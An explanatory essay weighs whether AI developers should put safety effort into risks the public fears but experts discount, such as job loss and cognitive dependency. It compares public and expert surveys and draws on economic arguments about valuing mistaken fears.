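# Should AI developers spend safety effort on risks the public fears but experts discount?

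## The question and the terms it depends on

Companies that build general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ people to find out how those systems could cause harm and to make that harm less likely. Staff, computing power and managers' attention are limited, so each developer has to choose which risks to work on. The public and experts who study AI for a living sometimes rank those risks differently. Should a developer put safety effort into a risk the public fears when experts consider it unlikely, minor or someone else's responsibility?

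A developer with money for one more safety team would probably assign it to job loss if it followed opinion polls. When Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% said they were worried about AI-driven job loss, more than for any other harm on a list of 20. The developer would choose differently if it followed expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 specialists in AI risk answered a survey anonymously in rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Of the 24 risks they rated, "dangerous capabilities" tied for the highest severity score. This category covers what an AI system could do in weapons design, deception or hacking, whether or not anyone intends the harm.

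An AI developer might have money for only one of two teams. A jobs team could track which occupations customers are automating and steer products towards helping workers rather than replacing them. A capabilities team could test whether each new model would help a novice make a weapon.

The choice is less clear-cut than it looks because the same panel did not dismiss the risk of job loss. It gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, even if companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. Job loss is a lower priority for developers because of who should address it. Saeri and colleagues assign structural harms of this kind to labour protections and competition policy "rather than developer safety teams".

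### What a safety team costs

Safety effort is the staff time, computing power and management attention a developer uses to reduce harm, along with the release delays and user restrictions it accepts for that purpose. If a company holds a model back for three weeks to run more tests, the delay counts as safety effort just as the testers' salaries do.

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 50% chance of an accident that injures 1,000 people has an expected harm of 500 injuries. A 2% chance of an accident that injures 100,000 has an expected harm of 2,000, so the rarer accident is four times as big a risk.

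Opportunity cost is the harm that the same effort would have prevented in its best alternative use. Suppose a new team could either halve the expected injuries from the more likely accident, preventing 250, or cut those from the rarer one by 5%, preventing 100. Assigning the team to the rarer accident would prevent 100 expected injuries at an opportunity cost of 250.

The standard rule of risk management leaves out that last step. Saeri and colleagues report that under ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, an organisation should rank risks by expected harm, meaning impact weighted by likelihood, and allocate effort in proportion to it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a similar aim, that institutions should be able to act in proportion to the severity and likelihood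 of AI's risks. Under this rule, a developer with ten safety staff facing the two accidents above would assign eight people to the rarer accident and two to the more likely one.

Under proportionality, small risks still get some effort. A risk that makes up a twentieth of the total expected harm gets a twentieth of the effort. The dispute is over whether a risk the public fears should get more than the share that experts' estimates would give it.

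The rule also leaves out how much good the effort would do, so it can assign eight people to the accident they can barely affect. For a single extra team, opportunity cost is the better guide. The proportional rule is a reasonable fallback when nobody knows which precautions work, as is often the case in AI. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel how tractable each risk was, and they caution that their ranking reflects perceived danger and is not a cost-benefit analysis.

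### Which risks are in dispute

A publicly feared risk is one that a large share of the public say worries them, whatever its measured size. An expert-discounted risk is one that a named group of experts rates as clearly less likely, less severe or less relevant to developers than the public does. Public fear and expert concern can each be high or low, giving four combinations.

| | High expert concern | Low expert concern |
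|---|---|---|
| **High public fear** | Misinformation: little argument about whether to spend | Reliance on AI for one's thinking: the disputed case |
| **Low public fear** | AI that escapes human control, on some polls: the rival use of the money | A chatbot's stilted prose: an ordinary product fault |

The question concerns the top right cell. Misinformation worried 52% of Anthropic's respondents, and false information was also among the five most severe risks in the Delphi study, so a developer that works on it pleases both groups. "Cognitive dependency", meaning that people lose the ability to think for themselves, worried 56%. The nearest category in the Delphi study, "overreliance and unsafe use", came 20th of 24 by severity. (The match is rough, since that category also takes in emotional attachment to chatbots and bad advice in emergencies.)

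Even this example is ambiguous, because a developer could cite the same study for discounting the risk or for taking it fairly seriously. Only the panel members who claimed expertise in overreliance rated its severity. When all 272 members picked the three risks that most concerned them, overreliance came eighth.

Measured public fear also varies between surveys. In Anthropic's survey, a rogue AI that destroys civilisation ranked last of 20 harms, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. Ten months later, after a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Anthropic had asked people to flag the harms that concerned them personally, whereas Quinnipiac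 asked about human survival directly. It is worth checking whether a public fear appears under more than one wording before debating what developers are obliged to do about it.

### Four ways to discount a risk

An expert may discount a feared risk because they think the harm is unlikely, minor, or someone else's job to prevent, or because they doubt that effort would help. A developer needs to know which reason applies, because the sensible response depends on it.

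The claim that a harm is unlikely is a factual one, and testing or time can show it to be wrong. A developer with doubts can run cheap tests, watch for early cases and decide in advance what evidence would make it spend more, all for much less than a full team would cost. The experts' certainty matters as well as their best guess. For a harm with a million victims, odds of one in 10,000 imply 100 expected victims, and odds of one in 100 imply 10,000. Panels are often bad at telling such odds apart. Saeri and colleagues, for example, found that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophic outcomes, particularly where there is no historical base rate.

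Calling a harm minor is partly a judgment of value. The Delphi study used one five-step scale for ten areas of harm, so the top step includes more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, and the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equivalent. The scale has columns for property damage and privacy, but none that obviously covers people ceasing to think for themselves or drifting away from their friends, which may be part of why overreliance scored so low. The researchers also acknowledge that the scale may not fully capture some of their panel's concerns. More data on how often a harm occurs won't settle a disagreement about how bad it is. The developer would do better to ask the people who would suffer it.

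Experts can discount a risk that is both likely and grave because they think addressing it is someone else's job. Saeri and colleagues break responsibility into three parts: who has the skills and resources to address a risk, who ought to take the lead on it, and whose actions contribute to it. These can fall to different parties. A developer's products contribute to job loss, and the developer has some say in how it designs and sells them, but it can't run an unemployment insurance scheme, as a government can. The expert panel gave makers of general-purpose models a median of 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility on nearly all 24 risks, and governments and regulators scored about as high. Because the experts gave one score for all three parts together, it is hard to say what they wanted developers to do. When experts discount a risk for this reason, the natural response for a developer is to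 find out whether the other party is acting and to give it what only the developer has, such as data on how customers use its models. If nobody is acting, there is much less reason to discount the risk.

The remaining doubts are about whether effort would work. An expert may consider a risk serious and still think that ten more engineers would achieve nothing. A small project to look for a remedy could still be worthwhile, and the developer can always choose not to release the product. A feared risk of modest size can also merit effort if it is easy to reduce. For example, its low severity ranking hardly matters if a two-week change to a chatbot removes most of the harm.

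### Who counts as an expert

Machine-learning researchers know how the models work but have no special training in how people lose jobs or become ill. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, about three quarters of them in universities and other research organisations. When asked what worried them most, about 3% named existential risk and 7% named jobs. The three harms they ticked most often from a list (disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime) were also the UK public's top three, so this group of experts does not discount those fears.

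A developer's employees see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders don't, but their income depends on the products. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than other researchers to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. Almost none of them named the environment as their chief worry, compared with 2% of researchers in universities and research organisations. But they were slightly more likely to name jobs (9% compared with 7%), so working in industry doesn't shift every answer in the same direction.

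Specialists in a particular harm understand that harm but may not know what next year's AI models will do. A psychiatrist, for example, knows how dependence develops in patients, and a labour economist knows what happened to workers after earlier waves of automation. Their view of a risk can differ greatly from that of AI researchers in general. In the Delphi study, only 34 of the 272 panellists claimed expertise in environmental harm, and their ratings made it one of five risks with a more than 10% chance of catastrophe even after cost-effective precautions.

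Trained forecasters are people with a record of accurate probability estimates, whatever the subject. Saeri and colleagues note that experts in a field often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best forecasters do. They describe their own panel as risk specialists without a forecasting record. Only 4% of the panellists who stated an employer worked at a frontier AI company.

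The claim that "experts discount this risk" is incomplete without saying which experts and why they discount it. Forecasters and harm specialists are best placed to judge whether a risk is likely. Engineers inside the company probably know best whether a fix would work. None of the four groups has much special authority on whose job a risk is, since the answer depends on views about fairness and law as well as on facts.

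### The main answers

Four answers recur, and a developer could combine them.

A developer could follow expert rankings and give each risk the effort that the best available estimates justify. Public alarm would not increase that effort, because spending more time on a smaller risk would leave less for a larger one.

A developer could give public fears weight regardless of whether experts share them. Roser (2026) uses five national surveys about AI to argue, in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, that the industry must take people's concerns much more seriously if it wants their trust. Others appeal to legitimacy, the right of a decision-maker to impose a decision on the people it affects. A developer might lack that right even when its decision is correct.

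A developer could reserve a share of its safety effort, perhaps a tenth, as insurance against expert error. It would accept some false alarms (feared risks that it acts on and that turn out to be negligible) to avoid a missed warning (a feared risk that experts or officials dismiss and that turns out to be real). Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

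A developer could also answer fears with information instead of safety work, on the view that explaining a mistake takes less effort than building protection against it. Anthropic found that 54% of people who use AI at work every day worry about job loss, compared with 70% of people who never use it. This fits that view, but the gap could also arise if people who already felt secure were quicker to adopt AI. O'Donovan and colleagues are wary of this approach because scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust of a technology on ignorance, an explanation that social research has found flawed.

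## What surveys show about where the public and experts disagree

All four answers assume that the public fears some risks that experts discount. The best way to check this is to ask both groups the same questions at about the same time. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) did this for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October.

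The experts were far more positive about AI in general, with 47% more excited than concerned about its growing use in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. People who are excited about AI overall can still worry about particular harms. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, the chapter of the study on specific harms, found the widest gap on job loss, which left 56% of the public and 25% of experts "extremely" or "very" concerned. Loss of human connection came next, at 57% and 37%.

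The experts were slightly more worried than the public about inaccurate information (70% compared with 66%), and the two groups were equally worried about biased decisions (55%). The public worried more than the experts about impersonation and misuse of data, but about two thirds of the experts were highly concerned about impersonation and six in ten about data misuse.

On two of these six harms, it is fair to describe the public as frightened and experts as relaxed, though a sizeable minority of experts shared the fear. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who works among AI specialists, discussed the results in September 2025 with Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research. Wiblin more or less shared the public's worry about weakened abilities and relationships but would not have ranked it first. That difference in ranking would matter to a developer setting priorities, even though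 nobody in the conversation thought the public was mistaken.

### How much depends on the choice of experts

McClain and colleagues drew their expert sample from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Those who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work related to AI could take part. Nobody has reliable figures on who makes up the field, so the researchers could not weight the replies, and the expert percentages describe only the people who answered. The public figures better represent their population, because Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random and weights the answers to match the adult population.

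These conference experts were also far more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them personally (76% against 24%). Their expectations could be well informed about their own careers and still be a poor guide to how a call-centre worker will fare.

Experts' views also differed by employer. Pew Research Center asked how confident people were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence, almost the same as the public's 59%, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. A developer that consulted only industry experts would therefore get a more reassuring view of its own conduct than it would from the wider field. The survey doesn't show whether the industry experts know something the academics don't or are defending their side.

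Among the experts, men were much more likely than women to expect AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years (63% compared with 36%), and women were far more worried about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information. But men and women had similar views on job loss, so a more gender-balanced panel would probably not have closed the gap between experts and the public on that issue.

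*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared the views of 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) with those of 212 members of the public. Most respondents lived in Europe. 83% of the public thought AI's current effect on society was negative, as did 46% of the practitioners. When asked about the longer term, 77% of the public and 51% of the practitioners expected a negative effect. Only 33% of the practitioners viewed AI's long-term impact favourably, whereas 56% of the conference experts had expected AI to be good for the country.

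Loakman and Lin used a convenience sample, recruited through university mailing lists, industry contacts, Reddit and a website where people fill in one another's surveys. Three in ten of their public respondents worked in technology. A panel recruited at random is a much better guide to public opinion than volunteers from Reddit, though Loakman and Lin fault the American study for relying on panel members. Even a random sample of 76 practitioners would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

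Both groups picked out similar areas as the ones AI was damaging. The reliability of information came first, which matches the American finding and fits the survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues. Three quite different samples of experts have now agreed with the public about misinformation, so it is hard to call it a risk that experts discount.

Loakman and Lin also found disagreement over whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data without explicit consent, a question that has more to do with rights than with danger. About 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners said no, while 4% of the public and 31% of practitioners were in favour. The practitioners may have had their own work in mind, since getting permission is slow and expensive.

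### What specialists in AI risk put first

Someone can publish excellent work on computer vision without having thought much about bioweapons or unemployment. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues addresses this better because it required panellists to have at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The 272 who qualified came from 37 countries. They answered from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

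For each risk in their own field, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Someone who put 50 points on level 3, 30 on level 4 and 20 on level 5 would give the risk an average severity of 3.7.

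The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if nothing changes, followed by two that matter once the mitigations are in place.

| Risk | Average severity, nothing changes | Chance of catastrophe, nothing changes | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing one another) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
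| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Environmental harm | Outside the top five | At least 10% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Outside the top five | At least 10% | 11% |

The top five are within 0.05 points of each other, so their exact order means little. In the last column, only five of the 24 risks stay above a 10% chance of catastrophe with mitigations. One is environmental harm and another is inequality and unemployment. The panel's analysts gave both about the same chance of catastrophe as dangerous capabilities, though people often describe these two risks as popular worries that serious analysts don't share.

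They end up level partly because the panel expected affordable precautions to reduce the other risks more. It estimated that mitigations would lower the risks from dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics by about 10 points each, and the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by about 9. The next largest drop was for AI misalignment (systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones), which fell 8 points to 9%. If those estimates are right, they strengthen the case for a capabilities team, since modest effort would prevent the most harm there. But Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into the drops. Those risks may be easier to reduce, or work on them may already be under way. The drops could also be larger simply because a risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one that starts at 12%.

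The percentages themselves need even more caution. The researchers invited 826 experts, either directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 completed the survey. The other 109 panellists came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. People who volunteer for a survey about AI's risks are probably more worried than those who ignore it, and they may be especially worried about their own speciality. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but those estimates are for a much bigger disaster, one that kills about 800 million people.

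Self-selection matters more here because the same people did not rate every risk. If they had, their general pessimism would have raised all the numbers together. Instead, 34 people rated environmental harm, 66 rated inequality and unemployment, and 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. The 12% figure for both environmental harm and dangerous capabilities therefore reflects how alarmed each group is as well as the risks themselves. It is decent evidence that people who study AI's environmental effects take them very seriously, but much weaker evidence that a single well-informed person would rate the two dangers equally.

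### Job loss and the environment

The conference experts had a low level of concern about job loss even though many of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in some occupations. About three quarters of both the experts and the public expected fewer cashiers within 20 years, and McClain and colleagues found that about half or more of each group expected fewer journalists, software engineers and factory workers. The experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer jobs compared with 33% of the public, but less pessimistic about musicians, teachers and doctors.

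Asked about jobs overall, 64% of the public but only 39% of the experts expected fewer. Many experts must have believed that new jobs would replace many of the lost ones, or that the losses would be limited to certain trades. They also expected the remaining work to improve: 73% thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. The disagreement in 2024 was thus largely about how the labour market would adjust. People who publish conference papers on machine learning don't have much special insight into that, and later employment figures are a better guide to who was right.

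The public's fear of job loss has lasted. In Anthropic's late 2025 survey, it was the top concern in every state and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). Pew's earlier figure of 56% and Anthropic's 64% don't show that worry rose, because Pew counted only people who were very or extremely concerned, while Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". On Pew's stricter standard, Anthropic's figure would have been lower than 64%, and quite possibly lower than 56%.

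People with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than people with a high-school education or less, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the fear. Anthropic suggests this is because educated workers' tasks overlap more with what customers ask AI to do. Worried people also don't seem to dismiss AI's economic promise. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 US adults by Axios and the polling firm CivicScience, in which people expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. Overall sentiment was slightly negative, at 42 on a scale of 0 to 100.

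People inside at least one AI developer expected more upheaval than the public did. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), puts the samples at 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August 2026. About 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with only 5% of US workers.

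Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar in strength among staff and the public. The two groups disagreed about how capable AI will become and how much time it saves. If people's expectations about their own work shape their view of unemployment, staff have more reason than the public to expect job losses. This nearly reverses the 2024 pattern, in which the people who knew AI best were the least worried about jobs.

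The change could be due to two years of rapid progress, or to comparing conference speakers with employees of a single company. People can also expect unemployment without worrying much about it, for example if they think AI will do most of their job and make them rich.

Anthropic ran both surveys and has an interest in their results. It wrote the questions, chose the 20 harms, and mentioned its own policy proposals when it published the public survey. The polling company YouGov collected the public's answers, which helps, and some of the results are unflattering. Only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, compared with 43% for independent experts. The staff survey deserves more suspicion because its respondents were answering their employer's questions about a technology whose rapid progress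 would make their employer more valuable. It shows what people at one developer believe, so it would be unwise to treat their forecasts as those of disinterested experts.

The Delphi result on unemployment is also hard to interpret, because the panel rated a broader risk. Saeri and colleagues shorten its name to "inequality and unemployment" in their write-up, but the panel rated "increased inequality and decline in employment quality". The definition covers the automation of jobs, but also worse jobs and exploitative relations between workers and employers. A panellist who expected full employment at miserable wages could have rated this risk as catastrophic. One panellist explained the high rating by starting with how deeply entrenched inequality is, and treated job losses as something that would aggravate it. The panel was clearly worried about what AI will do to workers, but the rating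 doesn't show how much of that worry was about unemployment.

Public and expert views on environmental harm are similarly hard to compare, because it wasn't among the specific concerns Pew reported for the public. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, very few AI researchers named the environment as their chief worry, but the Delphi specialists put it level with bioweapons and hacking. A developer could truthfully say that experts discount this risk or rank it among the gravest, depending on which survey it cited.

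### Weakened minds and weaker ties

The public's other large fear is that AI will leave people less able to think and less connected to one another. In Anthropic's survey, 56% of people were worried about cognitive dependency, and 57% of the public in Pew's were highly concerned about loss of human connection. These fears are unlikely to be just a product of the options surveys list, because when Pew asked people to name AI's main risks in their own words, Yam told Wiblin, the leading answers were the erosion of human abilities and the loss of control. One respondent, a schoolteacher, wrote that children need adults to pass on curiosity and problem-solving so that they don't leave the struggle of learning to AI.

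The fear of becoming dependent on AI seems to be mostly about the future, or about other people. Anthropic asked how disruptive it would be if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Only about a fifth of those who feared dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't fear it. But people who fear dependency may well avoid AI for that reason, and those who already depend on it may not see that as a problem, so the result doesn't show that the fear is unfounded. The question also leaves out children. In a separate set of interviews with 81,000 Claude users, teachers and other educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average user to report seeing people's thinking skills deteriorate, presumably in their students.

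It is harder to tell how much experts discount this fear than how much they discount job loss. The conference experts were 20 points less worried than the public about human connection. In a single survey, the Delphi panel ranked overreliance 20th by severity but 8th as a top concern, a difference worth explaining.

The list of concerns and the severity ratings came from different groups, since only the 111 self-declared specialists judged severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may seem more salient than those inside it. If so, non-specialists would have pushed overreliance up the list of concerns, much as the public does. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in the severity scale. Its thresholds may also be easier to picture for security disasters than for gradual social change, such as people losing the habit of thinking for themselves.

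The two questions can also produce different rankings, because the severity score favours a small chance of disaster over the certainty of something milder. A risk that is sure to cause minor harm, which is level 2, has an average severity of 2. A risk with a 70% chance of causing negligible harm and a 30% chance of causing catastrophe averages 2.2, so it ranks higher even though it will most likely do almost nothing. A panellist naming the risks most likely to trouble people over the next five years could sensibly choose the first. Many experts plausibly see overreliance as that kind of risk, since people already rely on chatbots and few expect this to cause a million deaths.

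Overreliance came eighth among the panellists' concerns, but at least 78% of them left it off their lists. Their choices were widely scattered. The most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, was on 26.8% of lists, and the fifth was on 21.6%. Nor does overreliance's 20th place mean that the panel thought the risk trivial, because all 24 risks got at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigations. The panel's low probabilities are probably too high, since 5% would be an alarming figure for people relying too much on chatbots. The order of the risks is therefore probably more informative than the percentages.

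The panel also never rated "cognitive dependency", the public's second-biggest fear, as its own category. Overreliance, which ranked 20th, is only a rough match, and part of the public's fear falls under a separate category, loss of human agency, whose definition mentions people "becoming cognitively enfeebled". The ranking for overreliance therefore doesn't show on its own that experts dismissed this fear.

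### Whose job the panel thought it was

The Delphi panel held developers and governments highly responsible for nearly every risk. It rated the people whom AI affects only 2 or 3 out of 5 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. These ratings give little support to a developer who accepts that a risk is serious but argues that the public expects the wrong people to deal with it. Experts who explained their ratings tended to argue that a developer's decisions about a model affect everyone who later uses it, so fixing a problem at the source is more effective than asking millions of users to take care. One compared AI with social media, where individuals share false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

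Another panellist, writing about biased outputs, dissented and compared developers with knife makers, arguing that if the law blames the maker more than the attacker, makers will eventually sell only blunt knives. Saeri and colleagues treat this kind of disagreement as largely a matter of values, since it depends on how much blame an indirect cause deserves, which more research would not settle.

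The panel's high scores for developers seem to conflict with the researchers' own view that problems such as inequality are not a job for safety teams. Both can be right if responsibility falls on the company as a whole. A developer influences job loss through which products it builds and whom it markets them to, and executives make those decisions with little input from safety engineers. The scores therefore support the claim that developers have some obligation to the public over job loss, but they don't show that the safety budget should pay for it.

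### Which risks belong to the question

The table below shows the surveys side by side. Percentages in the second and third columns are the shares of people who were extremely or very concerned in 2024, unless a cell is marked otherwise. The Delphi figures measure severity or the chance of catastrophe, so they cannot be compared directly with the percentages to their left.

| Risk | Public | Conference experts (Pew Research Center) | Delphi panel (Saeri and colleagues) | How well the questions match |
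|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 56%; 64% at least somewhat worried (Anthropic) | 25% | 11% chance of catastrophe with mitigations | Poorly: the panel's category adds inequality and bad jobs |
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 37% | Overreliance: 20th by severity, 8th as a concern | Partly: overreliance includes weaker social ties |
| Cognitive dependency | 56% at least somewhat worried (Anthropic) | Not reported | Divided between overreliance and loss of human agency | Poorly |
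| Inaccurate information | 66% | 70% | Fifth by severity | Well |
| Biased decisions | 55% | 55% | Outside the top five | Fairly well |
| Impersonation | Higher than the experts | About two thirds | Outside the top five | Partly: the panel rated fraud and scams together |
| Misuse of data | Higher than the experts | 60% | Outside the top five | Partly: the panel rated loss of privacy |
| Environmental harm | Not reported | Not reported | 12% chance of catastrophe with mitigations | No matching public figure |
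| AI beyond human control | 27% or 73%, depending on the wording | Not reported | Misalignment: 9% chance of catastrophe with mitigations | Poorly |

Experts and the public both worry about inaccurate information, bias, impersonation and misuse of data, so a developer can work on these risks without choosing between its advisers and the public. AI beyond human control also doesn't fit the description of a risk that the public fears but experts discount. The public's fear of it varies widely depending on the question asked, and specialists who put the chance of catastrophe at 9% are not dismissing it.

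Loss of human connection and cognitive dependency are clearly among the risks that the public fears but experts discount. Surveys find public fear of both under several question wordings. In a matched survey, experts rated loss of human connection lower than the public did. The category closest to both risks also came near the bottom of the experts' severity ranking, although the expert evidence on dependency is thin.

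The question also applies to job loss, but more narrowly. AI researchers in 2024 were much less worried about it than the public was, but the risk specialists rated the harm to workers as grave, and staff at one leading developer now expect AI to take over more of their work than the public does. A developer can therefore no longer rely on a general claim that experts consider the fear exaggerated. The remaining dispute is over how much of the remedy should come from safety effort and how much from governments or the company's commercial decisions. Much the same is true of environmental harm, except that these surveys don't establish how many people fear it.

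## The economics of spending on a fear that experts think mistaken

Suppose a developer is considering work on cognitive dependency even though experts seem to rate the risk low. What would the work achieve if the experts are right? *Trouble in Happyville* (Portney, 1992), a puzzle about drinking water, is a well-known version of this problem in economics.

### The puzzle

Happyville is an imaginary town of 1,000 adults. Its water contains a natural substance that every resident suspects of causing the town's above-average cancer rate, and each of them would truly pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The town's Director of Environmental Protection asks the ten best risk assessors in the world to test the substance. All ten find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses than the residents drink. They can't prove that it is harmless, but they would stake their reputations that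 it is. Several of them work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer, so nobody can blame the finding on industry bias. The Director has explained all this repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust government officials and are still frightened.

Portney asks whether the annual benefits of removing the substance are $1,000,000, zero, or something in between. He gives no answer and invites readers to send him theirs.

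Economists usually measure a benefit by what people will pay for it, which puts the value of the treatment system at $1,000,000. They don't check whether someone who buys an expensive vitamin has correct beliefs about vitamins. The argument for valuing the system at zero is that the residents want to avoid cancer, and it would not prevent any cases.

Robinson and Hammitt (2011), in *Behavioral Economics and Regulatory Analysis*, look for a middle position. They want analysts to rely on people's own preferences, but also to work to ensure that those preferences are informed and carefully considered. They also warn that officials could abuse a power to override preferences without good evidence. The warning applies to AI developers, who save money whenever they decide that a public fear is irrational. But Happyville is a hard case for Robinson and Hammitt's approach, because its residents have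 heard the evidence and don't believe it.

Portney's second question is closer to a company's position. Suppose the contamination is industrial, the $1,000 figure comes from a state-of-the-art survey, and someone has sued the polluter. Would a person who answered $1,000,000 to the first question also make the polluter pay $1,000,000 a year in damages when the best risk assessors still find no evidence of cancer?

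Someone could consistently say no, because in the original story the residents spend their own money on their own peace of mind, whereas here they name a sum for someone else to pay. If courts awarded damages for groundless fears, a company's rivals would also have a reason to spread those fears.

But the polluter put something in the water without asking, and the residents may feel that they shouldn't have to buy back what they already had. If so, the right measure may be the least they would accept as compensation rather than the most they would pay. Robinson and Hammitt report that many studies find substantial differences between the two amounts, and people tend to value a change more highly when they see it as a loss. Blaming a company could therefore either increase the amount it owes or eliminate it.

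A developer can spend money on a fear without admitting liability for it. Its bigger problem is that it knows much less than the Director does about what people want. People give up nothing by telling a pollster they are worried, so the Americans who told Anthropic they worry about cognitive dependency might not accept a slower or more expensive chatbot in return for protection from it.

### Why a Director who thinks the water is safe might still clean it

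Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare two well-meaning Directors. A "populist" Director maximises the residents' welfare as judged by their beliefs, and so invests in cleaning the water. A "paternalistic" Director judges their welfare by his own belief that the water is fine, but even he may invest, because he has to account for how the residents respond to what he does.

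Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose each frightened resident buys bottled water, which costs $300 a year more than tap water. The town then wastes $300,000 a year avoiding harmless water. If a treatment plant costs $250,000 a year and everyone goes back to the tap, the town is $50,000 a year better off, even though the plant prevents no cancers. The paternalist would refuse to build the plant at $400,000 a year, while the populist would build it at any price below $1,000,000.

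The paternalist uses the residents' beliefs to predict what they will do and his own beliefs to judge whether the result is good for them. His case for the plant depends on the residents trusting it. If only half of them went back to drinking tap water, the town would save $150,000, which is less than the plant would cost.

People who underestimate a risk can create a similar problem. The working paper *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* finds that in many situations the regulator's best adjustment depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk. For example, treating the water could help both a town that avoids safe water and a town that unknowingly drinks dangerous water.

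Fearful behaviour can also cause deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, describes how Americans who were afraid to fly after the attacks of September 11, 2001 drove instead, which is more dangerous. New airport security might have saved lives by reassuring people enough to fly, or caused deaths, perhaps hundreds, if the inconvenience put more people off flying. Sunstein regards the net effect as a technical question, and it can only be settled by finding out how travellers respond.

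The argument for spending on a mistaken fear applies to AI when the fear keeps people away from something that would have helped them. A student might give up training as a translator because she expects AI to take the work. If she is wrong, she has given up a career needlessly, and a developer could help by publishing data on which tasks its customers automate. Someone who avoids chatbots for fear of becoming dependent loses only the help the chatbots would have given, which may not be much. Developers are likely to overestimate that loss. They also earn money when nervous customers come back, so they could reasonably pay for this kind of reassurance from the product budget.

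### Counting fear as a harm

Being frightened is unpleasant even if nothing bad happens. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, sets out a model in which people's well-being depends on the risks they perceive as well as the risks they actually face, partly because of the fear itself. Sunstein reaches a similar view and gives himself as an example. He flew about a week after the attacks and had a "pretty miserable" night beforehand, although he believed the danger was very low.

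Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, proposes putting a monetary value on fear, as regulators already do for minor ailments such as headaches and coughs. Regulators would predict how many "fear-days" a regulation would prevent and multiply that number by a standard cost per day. Researchers would estimate that cost by interviewing people about how much they would pay to avoid a day of fear.

Suppose each Happyville resident has 20 fear-days a year, at $10 each. That adds $200 per person, or $200,000 for the town, to the $300,000 it wastes on bottled water. The benefits of treatment are now $500,000, so the $400,000 plant is worth building. This is a principled way to reach an answer between zero and $1,000,000. It leaves out the remaining $500,000, which is what the residents would pay to prevent cancers that the water doesn't cause. (Adding the fear-days to the full $1,000,000 would probably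 count them twice, since people who say they would pay $1,000 are presumably paying partly for relief.)

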